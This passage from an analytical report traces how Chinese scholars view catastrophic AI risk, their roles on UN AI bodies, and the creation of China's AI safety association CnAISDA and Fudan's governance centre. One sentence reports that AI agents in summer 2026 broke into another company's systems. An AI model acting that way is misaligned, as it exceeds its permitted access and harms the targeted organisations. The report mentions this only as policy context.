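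Lu Chuanying lists the technical path to artificial general intelligence, the date of its arrival and its effects on society among the things nobody can reliably foresee. This is a reason to distrust both confident forecasts of catastrophe and confident reassurances.

At the Hong Kong forum, the objections came mostly from technologists. Gong Ke, an engineer who directs an institute on AI strategy, called AI a human-built engineering system rather than an uncontrollable natural force. He compared it with civil aviation, where innovation continues under strict safety rules. The comparison supports regulation but overstates how well AI is understood. Engineers understand why an aircraft flies, whereas according to the Science paper, researchers could test large models only by trial and error.

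Other scholars argue from poverty that patients without doctors are in danger today, and that cautious rules also lead to deaths when they delay useful medical systems. Xue sympathizes strongly with this view. In July 2024 he told Xinmin Evening News that the world was falling behind on the United Nations development goals, and cited an analysis finding that AI could help with 134 of their 169 targets. In the same interview he called for serious attention to AI safety. He thinks development and safety go together, and the scholars who put development first differ from him mainly in what they would give up when the two conflict.

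Some economists worry more about jobs than about extinction. Daniel Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, quotes Nie Huihua of Renmin University, who thinks AI benefits business owners and not workers, and Cai Fang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who links industrial robots to lost jobs. Others Fu quotes consider large language models overhyped. If they were right, loss of control would be further away. But most of their remarks date from before the summer of 2026, when agents showed they could break into another company's systems.

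The argument that catastrophic AI risk is an American framing became prominent in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down. In the Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), Liu Dian of Fudan's China Institute argued that tougher tests and outside audits would hold back smaller competitors more than the leaders. Liang Huaixin of the University of International Business and Economics saw the call as a wish to preserve American advantage. Both could point to Amodei's essay, which also supported export controls and called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger.

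Liu's point about costs is sound. A $20 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earned $20 billion, and 10% for one that earned $200 million. Bengio and colleagues would reduce the problem by protecting low-risk research and concentrating on the few most powerful models. That would spare most start-ups, but not a Chinese company that had reached the frontier with less money than its American rivals.

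The argument about motives is weaker, because a warning can serve a company's interests and still be true. The Global Times, a state newspaper, also made its theory very hard to refute, because both a call for restraint and a refusal of it could count as containment. Two days earlier, it had carried a report by Qi Xijia (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, in which experts saw the same aim of containing China among Americans who opposed a slowdown.

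Chinese scholars have some reason to doubt American sincerity. According to a report from Fudan University's CGAIG, the United States and some other Western countries have moved from preventing loss of control to competing over technology. The report cites President Trump's repeal of President Biden's AI order. Xiao's more recent account is more hopeful, noting that the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security in June 2026.

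Scholars who reject a slowdown can still take the danger seriously. Gao Wen, the computer scientist who lectured to the Politburo in 2018, told the Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount", but he would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Xue has similar fears about AI. Gong wanted the law to require companies to report AI incidents.

### How common each view is

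No published survey with a stated sample appears to show how many Chinese governance scholars hold each of these views. The closest is a survey by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published in March 2023. Daniel Fu reports that most of the experts surveyed viewed the development of large language models negatively. He gives no sample size, and cautions that the survey came out before China's first AI chatbot. A negative view is also ambiguous, since an expert might have thought such models dangerous or merely a waste of money.

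Collections of quotations can't fill the gap. MIRI gathered statements that show Chinese willingness to cooperate, and the Global Times interviewed analysts for an article about American motives, so both got the kind of statements they were looking for. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang looked more broadly at China's technology and policy circles after the calls for a slowdown. Their Carnegie Endowment article, *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, reports scepticism rather than rejection, much like the reaction in the United States.

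Among the general public, more than 85% of Chinese respondents in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with less than 45% of Americans, according to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*. Xue told the People's Daily that Europeans and Americans remember the pain of earlier industrial revolutions, while those technologies were already mature when they reached China. *China's Last Bus* suggests that Chinese people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s may embrace AI partly because they fear being left behind.

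## Chinese academics on UN and other international bodies from 2023

Since 2023, Chinese academics have advised the United Nations (UN) on AI, joined its new scientific panel and contributed to an international report on AI safety. They serve on the UN bodies in a personal capacity, representing neither a government nor an employer, but they work for institutions where the Chinese Communist Party has a say in who runs them. Comparing them with Chinese officials who spoke at the same meetings gives some idea of how independent they are.

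### Zeng Yi at the Security Council

On 18 July 2023 the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI. Britain, which was presiding, invited two outside experts: Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi, who had drafted the Beijing principles. Zeng later published a version of his speech, *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), in which he gives his post as director of a research centre on AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He offered the Council his "personal view", according to the record of its *9381st meeting* (2023).

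Zeng said that today's AI systems process information without understanding it, so nobody should trust them as responsible agents. He found it misleading for a chatbot to say "I think" when there is no "I" in the model. He therefore argued that AI should not make life-and-death decisions or conduct negotiations between countries, where it could amplify human weaknesses such as distrust. He also said that people should control every AI-enabled weapon and that operators should not have to supervise more than they can follow.

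Zeng then said that both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of human extinction. In the near term, he said, AI could exploit human weaknesses without knowing what life and death are. He considered current AI's lack of intelligence part of the danger, although many others who see it as unintelligent worry less for that reason. In the long term, he said, a superintelligence would need a reason to protect humanity, and nobody has found one yet. He thought a solution might take decades.

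China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke later in the same meeting.

| Subject | Zeng Yi | Zhang Jun |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Possible from both near-term and long-term AI | Not mentioned, but AI must not run away "like a wild horse" |
| Nuclear weapons | Humans should always make the final decision | Not mentioned |
| Other weapons | Human control of all AI-enabled weapons | No "autonomous machine killing"; no use of AI to seek military hegemony |
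| Security Council | Should consider an expert working group on AI | Could study how AI affects conflicts |
| Rival countries | No criticism | "Certain developed countries" obstruct others' technology |
| Role of the UN | Central | Central and coordinating |

Zeng went further than his government on extinction, nuclear weapons and what the Council should do, and left the complaints about Western technology policy to Ambassador Zhang. He did not contradict Zhang, so the meeting does not show whether a Chinese scientist could have opposed the government's position. Zhang thanked him for his insights, and Zeng notes that the Global Times published his speech the next day.

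Zeng's remark on nuclear weapons also bears on the disputed origins of the Biden–Xi statement. He made it 16 months before the two presidents met in Lima and nine months before Brookings published the understanding reached in its talks with Tsinghua. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the same principle at the meeting where Zeng spoke. Chinese officials had therefore heard it from several sources, which makes it harder to credit any single dialogue with the statement.

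Brazil's ambassador warned against concentrating the discussion in the Security Council, which has 15 members. He thought the General Assembly, where every country has a seat, was better suited to a long-term discussion of AI. The Assembly has since created both of the UN's new AI bodies. Both deal only with civilian AI, so neither covers the weapons that worried Zeng.

### How the bodies choose their members

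Four bodies matter here. Three consist of experts, and the fourth is a recurring conference of governments that other groups can attend.

| Body | Task | How people get a seat | Chinese members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI (2023–2024) | Advise the Secretary-General on international cooperation | The Secretary-General chose them | Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences; Zhang Linghan, China University of Political Science and Law |
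| Expert panel of the International AI Safety Report | Advise the writers of a scientific report on general-purpose AI | Governments and international organisations nominated them | Zeng Yi, for the first full edition (January 2025) |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (from 2026) | Assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects every year | The Secretary-General recommended 40 people and the General Assembly appointed them | Song Haitao, Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute; Wang Jian, Chinese Academy of Engineering |
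| Global Dialogue on AI Governance (from 2026) | Let countries compare policies and look for common ground | No fixed members; open to all UN member states, companies, scholars and civil society | None; ministers and diplomats speak for China |

The temporary advisory body proposed both the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The report presents the group's collective view, so Zeng's and Zhang Linghan's individual contributions cannot be identified from it. Their priorities probably differed, since Zeng warns of extinction while Zhang wants governance to separate immediate risks from uncertain future ones.

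Britain, not the UN, commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the Bletchley summit, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Countries nominated their own members to the report's panel, so Zeng's seat there was more directly linked to a government than his seat on the advisory body. However, the independent writers decided the final text.

The UN's scientific panel had a more open selection process. The UN says it received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries in late 2025, so about one applicant in 65 got a seat. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Expertise came first, but the UN also wanted a balance of regions and sexes, and gave "due consideration" to governments' nominations. China has two members, the most allowed for any nationality.

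Neither Chinese member comes from the policy institutes at Tsinghua, Peking or Fudan. Wang Jian, a cloud computing specialist, founded Alibaba Cloud. Song is president of the Shanghai institute, according to newpages.asia's *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected*. China Daily (2026) also connects him with Shanghai Jiao Tong University. As with the Politburo's study sessions on AI, the seats went to technologists. Scholars such as Xue Lan and Xiao Qian have to influence the panel from outside.

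The panel reviews existing research and may not prescribe policy. It presents its report at the Global Dialogue, which is chaired by two countries. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session. An English summary of *AI Governance Pursues Balanced Development and Security* (2026), an article by Fudan's Jiang Tianjiao, overstates the panel's power by crediting it with making policy recommendations and hosting the Dialogue.

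### Song Haitao and the industry minister

The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 with the panel's preliminary report. Song presented the findings of the working group on building a reliable system of governance. Later that day, Li Lecheng, China's industry minister, gave the national statement. The United Nations' automatic transcript, *Setting the Scene*, includes both speeches.

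Song spoke mainly about measurement. He said policymakers measure money, computing power and what AI systems can do, but should also look at institutions, training and the effects of their policies. He said methods of measurement were falling behind the technology and his group had too little evidence from developing countries. He added that researchers could hardly measure the impact of governance on a company or a country.

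Song also praised China, the only country he singled out, for helping developing countries through its cooperation with the UN. He described open-source AI as an opportunity for poorer countries. Li made both points in his own speech, calling open-source AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and citing DeepSeek. Unlike Li, Song warned that open source could not solve everything.

The transcript records an interpreter's translation of Song's Chinese, so its exact wording is unreliable. Still, a summary of scientific findings is an odd place to praise one's own country, particularly since the UN says the panel represents no country's interests.

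Panel members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and the UN does not review their findings. Disclosure works well for interests such as shareholdings, which readers can take into account. It is less useful when a member's career depends on staying on good terms with the authorities, because readers can't tell what the member changed or left out as a result.

There are similar doubts about members from other countries. When the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee, saying he managed a leading state-owned bank. Britain asked the members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Publishing them would help outsiders see whether a member had blocked a finding.

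A finding that embarrassed Beijing would be a harder test of Song's and Wang's independence. For example, if the panel concluded that open-weight models make biological misuse much easier and that Chinese companies release many of the most capable ones, and both men publicly accepted this, that would be much better evidence of their independence than anything Song said in Geneva.

### Xue Lan and his institute at the UN

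Xue's institute, I-AIIG, works with the UN mainly by joining consultations and organising events. In March 2026 Xue spoke at a consultation for the Global Dialogue. According to I-AIIG's *Professor Xue Lan Addresses UN Global Dialogue Consultation on AI Governance* (2026), he called the Dialogue "timely and important" and wanted national systems of rules to work together better. He described managing risk and promoting development as parts of one agenda. The minister, Li, made nearly the same point in Geneva when speaking of balancing development and safety.

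Xue was more specific on 6 July, when I-AIIG and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance held an official side event at the Dialogue for nearly 200 people. The speakers included Song, Maria Ressa (who co-chairs the scientific panel with Bengio) and Shen Jian (a deputy head of China's mission in Geneva). The Minderoo Foundation, which also funds the Tsinghua–Brookings talks, was one of the event's partners.

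I-AIIG (2026) reports that Xue called on scientists to defend openness and mutual trust, on governments to spend more on joint research and exchanges, and on both to create "safe zones" for cooperation on subjects such as AI safety. In a safe zone, researchers from rival countries could presumably keep working together while their governments restricted other contacts. He also criticised excluding researchers because of their nationality.

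The proposal would be hard to carry out because somebody has to decide what belongs in the zone, and some safety research also helps attackers. American officials might allow joint tests of whether models deceive users but forbid joint tests of how well models can hack. That would exclude Chinese researchers from one of the areas where a shared understanding of the risk matters most.

Song told the event that scientists also need access to frontier systems, computing power and practical evidence, which closer work with companies would give them. Without that access, scientists in a safe zone could agree on general principles but learn little about the newest models. Xue also wanted national AI safety research institutions to cooperate more closely, which would presumably benefit China's own network, CnAISDA.

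Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who sits on I-AIIG's academic committee, argued that AI should operate inside a "safe envelope", with limits on its behaviour that countries had agreed on. The Global Dialogue could discuss such limits but has no power to impose them.

On 23 September, during the General Assembly's annual session, experts met at the UN University's policy research centre in New York to discuss practical approaches to governance. I-AIIG lists the meeting among its forums. Such events give Xue regular contact with UN officials and foreign scientists, but they are weak evidence of influence because the UN hears from so many people, including nearly 4,000 participants in the Geneva Dialogue alone.

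### Why Beijing prefers the UN

China's official argument is about fairness. In 2023 Zhang Jun told the Security Council that developing countries needed more representation and decision-making power in AI. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026), Jia Guide, China's ambassador in Geneva, called the UN the main channel for AI governance during the 2026 Dialogue. The argument has some force, because a model released in California or Hangzhou affects people in Lesotho, whose government has no seat in the G7.

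The UN also suits China's interests. China is a permanent member of the Security Council and works closely with the Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries. China and Zambia also lead a smaller group of friendly countries on AI capacity building, according to China Daily. But in smaller Western-led groups, China may be absent or outnumbered. Zhang complained in 2023 about "exclusive small clubs".

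These coalitions help China put its concerns on the agenda. In Geneva, Zambia's ambassador spoke for the capacity-building group, which asked for training and data centres and urged countries not to impose unilateral economic measures that violate international law. That wording could easily cover American export controls on chips, though the statement did not name them. Many poorer countries want the training for their own reasons, but by joining the group they also support China's complaint.

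China's appeals to sovereignty also serve two purposes. Jia defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides. That right protects a government that wants to buy both American chips and Chinese models. It also gives Chinese companies a principle to cite when the US government asks other countries not to buy from them.

Neither the UN's AI panel nor its AI Dialogue can inspect a laboratory, stop a model's release or limit a weapon. China can therefore support international governance at the UN without accepting any new restriction on its own companies or army. The same is true of every other country, which is probably one reason the General Assembly could create both bodies by consensus.

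Chinese scholars largely share this preference. Xiao Qian, who was in Geneva in July, singled out the panel's message that the "AI divide" increasingly concerns who can shape the technology, not just who can use it. Xiao (2026) wrote in *China's vision for global AI governance* that uses in health or farming are often more immediate for developing countries than debates over frontier models. She praised a series of Chinese initiatives and criticised none. Her article for CGTN, a state broadcaster, was much closer to the official line than her work on malfunctions that look like attacks.

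### The critics

The United States is the most important critic of the UN's role. In February 2026 it demanded a recorded vote on the scientific panel and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach". The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States against. The American delegate warned the UN not to regulate or stifle AI. The objection was wrong about the two bodies, which have no such power. It is more reasonable as a worry about the future, because Guterres called for common safety baselines for frontier systems in his Geneva speech.

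At the 2023 Security Council meeting, Zhang defended the principle that each country may choose rules suited to its own conditions. Minutes later, the American delegate said, without mentioning China, that no country should use AI "to censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". A UN principle of the kind Zhang defended could make such uses harder to criticise.

China's claim to speak for countries left behind is also a little awkward. Guterres told the Dialogue that the computing power, data and talent behind the most advanced AI belong to a handful of companies and countries. Saudi Arabia's technology minister said that two countries hold 90% of the world's computing power for AI. He didn't name them, but he must have meant the United States and China. China can still help poorer countries catch up, but on this measure it is one of the two countries furthest ahead.

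Speed is another concern. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that when Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, was asked about giving poorer countries real power over AI's rules, she began by conceding that the UN "is always the sum of 193 member states". At the Geneva session, this meant that most countries had three minutes each, and the organisers cut off the microphone when a speaker ran over. The next session is not until 2027.

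The panel produced a preliminary report within five months of its appointment, faster than this criticism suggests. But a quick report is of limited use if the countries and companies concerned make their decisions elsewhere. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that G7 leaders met executives from frontier AI companies in France within about six weeks of the Geneva session. China is not a member of the G7, and the United States voted against the UN's panel, so neither forum had the full support of both leading AI powers.

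In *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇*, an October 2026 article on the state of global AI governance, Xue wrote that the UN is good at hearing everyone and building consensus but lacks the resources and ability to carry out decisions. He also doubted that its strict procedures could keep up with such a fast-changing technology. China's minister and ambassadors did not make these criticisms in Geneva.

Xue still calls the UN the main channel, but he wants it to have a narrower role, concentrating on core functions such as capacity building. Standards bodies and research institutes would handle technical questions, such as whether one country should accept another's safety tests. The most sensitive subjects would go to talks between the great powers or within small groups of countries. This division of labour is sensible, but it fits poorly with the official emphasis on equality, because most countries would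 have no part in discussions about the greatest dangers.

In the article, Xue praises Xi Jinping's proposals at length and accuses the United States of presenting a technology blockade as governance. He also welcomes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China initiated, as a step towards combining the UN's legitimacy with the power to act. He disagrees with official policy about what the UN can realistically do, but presents his disagreement as advice on how to make Chinese policy work.

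He also identifies the main weakness of his plan, which is that it would need arrangements for the UN to recognise technical standards written elsewhere and for agreements between the United States and China to become rules for other countries. He does not say who should design these arrangements, but he warns that without them, dividing the work among more bodies would only make governance more fragmented.

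## How academics built China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, 2023 to 2025

AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that study and reduce the risks of AI, in some cases by testing the most capable models. The first two, in Britain and the United States, came out of a summit held outside Beijing's preferred forum, the UN. China got its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025, after a group of academics centred on Tsinghua worked towards one for about a year. The association represents China abroad, but it has a much smaller role at home than the British institute does.

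### From Bletchley to San Francisco

Britain held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China despite fierce opposition. A vice minister of science and technology led a delegation of academics, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). China signed the Bletchley Declaration with Britain, the United States, the European Union and 25 other countries.

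The signatories accepted that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it, and promised to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety. The declaration required nothing of Chinese companies, but Chinese scientists who worried about catastrophe could now point to their own government's signature. China could also cite the word "inclusive" to argue for a place in any network that followed.

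China had no counterpart to the AI safety institutes at first. In May 2024, a group of governments agreed in Seoul to link their safety institutes. China attended the meeting but was not part of the agreement. The network had ten members when it first met, in San Francisco that November, and a few Chinese experts joined some sessions as individuals. DigiChina offers several possible reasons for China's absence. The Chinese bureaucracy may have moved too slowly, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not having it invited.

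### The rival bids of 2024

Several Chinese groups wanted to be the national AI safety institute. In June 2024, Max Tegmark raised the idea of such an institute at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory, and Chinese panellists responded warmly. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month. A safety institute opened in Shanghai in July, and another, which Zeng leads, opened in Beijing in September. Singer and colleagues report that websites also appeared claiming to represent a Chinese institute.

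Chinese organizations were already doing much of the work of an AI safety institute, but no single one did all of it. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, an October 2024 survey by the American think tank IAPS (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), describes BAAI as closely involved in dialogues with Western scientists on extreme risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory was stronger in technical research and safety evaluations but had done little abroad.

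In September 2024 Zeng showed a slide at the UN that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as China's rough equivalent of a safety institute. The name is a literal translation of CnAISDA's current Chinese name. Either somebody had settled part of the plan five months before the launch, or the eventual winners adopted a name that was already in use. The Internet Archive first captured an anonymous website with the same Chinese name that September, but Chinese and foreign experts in Beijing were still saying in early November that China had announced nothing.

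The government combined existing institutions instead of choosing one, but the founding members did not include the Beijing and Shanghai safety institutes that had opened in 2024. Zeng still joined through his post at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge also inaugurated an international research network on AI development and governance, according to Liu Chao Lab, a research group at Beijing Normal University.

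### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA's website was online by 6 February 2025, and the official list of events around the Paris AI Action Summit described the association as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". It launched on 11 February at a side event that I-AIIG organised with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a research body led by Andrew Yao. According to I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), Xue Lan told the audience that the association would represent China in dealings with safety institutes around the world. He presented it as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing had issued in October 2023.

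The speakers had different interests. Tegmark wanted powerful systems to pass safety evaluations before release, as medicines do. Hu Guodong, from a laboratory of China's industry ministry, talked mostly about how AI was helping farming, business and health care. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, made the best case for a body like CnAISDA. He argued that countries can handle deepfakes mainly through their own laws, but that preventing a loss of control depends on coordination among the few countries with frontier AI. A network of safety institutes could be the start of that coordination.

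CnAISDA's founders say it was established in February 2025, and DigiChina described the association that month. MIRI dates the founding to June 2025, almost certainly by mistake. It cites CnAISDA's website and the Carnegie Endowment study by Singer and colleagues, which was published on 16 June 2025, so MIRI's compilers probably mistook the study's publication date for the founding date.

### What the founding document proposes

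At the launch, CnAISDA shared an initiative with six proposals, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in English and Chinese. The initiative keeps the UN as the central platform for consultation but gives safety institutes an active role alongside the UN. It also proposes joint work against terrorist uses of AI, more spending on safety research, and help for countries that are behind.

The proposal on severe risks is the most ambitious. The English text calls for scientists and governments to agree on red lines and set "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text asks for early warnings about such systems but does not mention thresholds. Setting a threshold requires deciding beforehand what counts as dangerous, so the English version is slightly firmer. The difference could easily have come from the translation.

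Another proposal is that the international community should be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. That fits poorly with the newspaper article in which Fu Ying introduced the association. She argued against Yoshua Bengio that open-source models, a Chinese strength, are safer in some ways because outsiders can inspect them for faults, though she granted that they may be easier to misuse. Inspection does help, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so a government that wanted to curb a dangerous open model would have to act before its release.

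### A network with a Tsinghua telephone number

CnAISDA has eight founding members. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* sorts them into three groups:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which are academic;
- BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which are state-backed laboratories;
- two think tanks under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology: CAICT (the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology) and CCID (the China Center for Information Industry Development).

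Tsinghua is clearly at the centre. The association's listed address and telephone number are both there, and so are many of its leading experts.

CAICT is obviously useful to the association, although the two ministry research arms look out of place among professors and laboratories. CAICT published a framework for AI security in 2018, evaluates models, and works closely with the industry alliance that many large Chinese AI companies belong to. If the association ever wanted companies to change their behaviour, CAICT would have the best connections of any member.

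CCID's inclusion is harder to explain. It had taken part in unofficial talks on the digital economy but had little to do with AI in particular. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the national semiconductor association, and part of its work serves the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or may speak for industrial development and balance the members who worry most about safety. The ministry may also have wanted a second seat. These explanations could all be true, and the association has not said what CCID does.

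The name reflects the same balance between safety and growth, with "Safety" before "Development" in English and after it in Chinese. The Chinese name also uses the word "network", which describes the body more accurately than "association". Singer and colleagues think the founders may have chosen "association" partly to avoid confusion with the international network that China had not joined.

The Chinese counterpart's tie to the government is unclear. Its founders said at the launch that they had government support, but no official had yet confirmed this in public. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning ministry, later did. Such confirmation does not by itself give the body a legal mandate, money or the right to demand information from companies.

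### What the British institute does at home

Britain created its institute inside the government and gave it staff who could test models. They check, for example, whether a model could help a beginner carry out a cyber attack. They also study how developers could build the safety cases that Xue and his co-authors had asked for in *Science*. The institute is now called the AI Security Institute.

| | British institute | CnAISDA |
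|---|---|---|
| Form | New government body | Network of existing institutions |
| Budget | £50 million a year at its founding | None of its own as of October 2025 |
| Staff | More than 100 | None of its own as of October 2025 |
| Tests of models | Biological and cyber capabilities, among others | None of its own, though some members run tests |
| Main task | Testing and research at home, with cooperation abroad | Dialogue with foreign institutes |

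Canada, France and India also built their institutes as networks. Unlike the French and Indian institutes, CnAISDA addresses the possibility that people might lose control of advanced AI, which neither country raised when it announced its institute in January 2025. In this respect CnAISDA is closer to the original British idea, but it lacks the engineers who would make that idea useful.

### The Carnegie study's thesis

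The Carnegie study is the fullest account of how CnAISDA came about. Singer and colleagues draw on dozens of interviews and many Chinese documents to describe the association's design and main figures, trace its history, and consider what it means for Chinese policy and international cooperation.

They argue that a few well-placed "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote an idea until somebody in power adopts it, brought the idea of a safety institute into Chinese policy from abroad. Chinese scientists first joined foreign colleagues in public statements about extreme risk. Bletchley then showed them what a government could do about that risk and gave them a reason to want their own institute. People such as Xue, Yao and Fu, who knew both the foreign debate and Chinese officials, reshaped the idea into something that would not slow Chinese companies down. No treaty obliged China to do any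 of this. The authors conclude that countries can adopt safety ideas from abroad when doing so serves their own interests, and that this may work better than a rigid international agreement.

The evidence that the idea came from abroad is strong. CnAISDA's founding document describes foreign institutes as working on evaluation, research and standards, which largely match the three functions Britain gave its institute in 2023. In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms also signed safety commitments much like those AI developers had made in Seoul seven months earlier. The competition of 2024 supports this too, because several groups tried to copy the foreign institution, which suggests that it was already known in China.

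The study has weaker evidence that these academics persuaded the state. It could not establish which part of the government backed CnAISDA, though it guesses that the planning ministry did, and influence on a decision is hard to show without knowing who made it. It also doesn't explain why the Tsinghua group succeeded while the Beijing and Shanghai institutes stayed outside. The Tsinghua group may have had the better argument, or officials may have preferred people they already knew.

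### A seat abroad

A less flattering reading is that the party-state wanted a place in the international talks and found professors willing to take it up. The timing fits this reading, since China was missing from the San Francisco meeting in November 2024 and its counterpart institute appeared less than three months later, just before the Paris summit. China also sent a more senior delegation to Paris than it had to Bletchley, with Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as Xi Jinping's special representative. CnAISDA's website was only in English, which suggests that the institute was not intended mainly for Chinese companies.

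Singer and colleagues accept much of this as an account of the government's motives, so the two readings overlap, and the founding document fits a mixture of them. A government that wanted only a seat could have left out loss of control, as France and India did, but the document includes existential risk. However, officials had little reason to remove a warning that imposed no obligations.

If the academics had convinced leaders that the danger was close, CnAISDA or something like it would probably have gained work inside China. If the state instead wanted representation, the association would probably have kept holding meetings.

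### Meetings and pledges, 2025 and 2026

CnAISDA has mostly held meetings. Its largest was a plenary session of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, with four winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize: Yao, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and David Patterson. Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre under the planning ministry, spoke there, according to Secrss, a Chinese security news site. In separate panels, foreign and Chinese experts discussed subjects such as how countries could verify an agreement on AI.

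At the plenary, CAICT led three other members in releasing a new framework of company safety commitments, which added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks to the pledges of December 2024. This is the closest the association has come to affecting Chinese companies, but it still fell well short. The pledges are voluntary, and DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, was absent from the second. Elmgren and colleagues also report that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by October 2025, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

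CnAISDA has had some difficulty finding partners. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI, a founding member, on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed organizations. The listing makes Americans more cautious about technical work with BAAI, though it does not forbid conversation. China also kept a lower profile at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, with a smaller delegation and fewer announcements than in Paris, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

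On 18 July 2026 the association held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, with CISS and I-AIIG among the co-hosts. More than 70 people came, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, according to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Yao named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over systems that work for long periods, and "cognitive erosion". The participants also discussed whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards. I-AIIG reports no agreement on this and no joint tests.

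### Safety work at home goes elsewhere

CnAISDA appears to have gained no domestic function of its own by December 2026. After the July meeting it promised to advance research on evaluation and promote standards, but it still described itself as a platform for dialogue. China did do more about AI safety at home in these years, but through other bodies, so CnAISDA's limited role does not prove the sceptics right.

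The government added AI risks to its national emergency plan on 25 February 2025, too soon after the association's Paris launch two weeks earlier for the association to have been the cause. CAICT invited companies to register for its own safety assessments in 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that in September 2026 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued the third version of its AI safety framework, and the regulator warned about loss of control and about AI's use in biology.

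Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Wei Kai of CAICT both appear among CnAISDA's leaders. In spring 2026 Zhou also became chair, and Wei a vice-chair, of a new group that seems to belong to TC260, alongside officials from the police ministry's research institute and two state cybersecurity bodies. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's evaluations, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

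Singer and colleagues predicted in 2025 that the association would matter mainly by raising its members' standing. Zhou's new post is consistent with that, but he already ran one of the country's main AI laboratories and would have been an obvious choice without CnAISDA. The two members in the new group's leadership come from a state laboratory and a ministry think tank, not from Tsinghua.

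## Fudan's centre and training for developing countries from 2025

The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) at Fudan University opened on the same day and at the same Shanghai conference as CnAISDA's largest meeting. CnAISDA deals mainly with foreign safety institutes, while CGAIG concentrates on poorer countries. It mainly offers them capacity building, which means training, tools and advice that help them use and govern AI.

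### The centre and its first year

Fudan's president, Jin Li, runs the city-backed centre, and a vice president, Chen Zhimin, is its executive director, according to Fudan University's *Fudan Just Launched the Global AI Governance Hub* (2025). The day after the launch, two UN under-secretaries-general brought delegations to Fudan: Amandeep Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, and Armida Alisjahbana, who heads the UN's economic commission for Asia and the Pacific. Chen told Alisjahbana about the centre's mission and early outputs.

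CGAIG lists four areas of research:

- rules and institutions for governing AI globally;
- the technical foundations of AI, and digital tools for governance;
- capacity building and global public goods;
- setting the global agenda on AI, and international communication.

The fourth area is closer to public diplomacy than to research, though public diplomacy has been an official duty of Chinese university think tanks since 2014. The programme includes little on security, even though Jiang Tianjiao, who writes on AI and nuclear command, is a research fellow at the centre.

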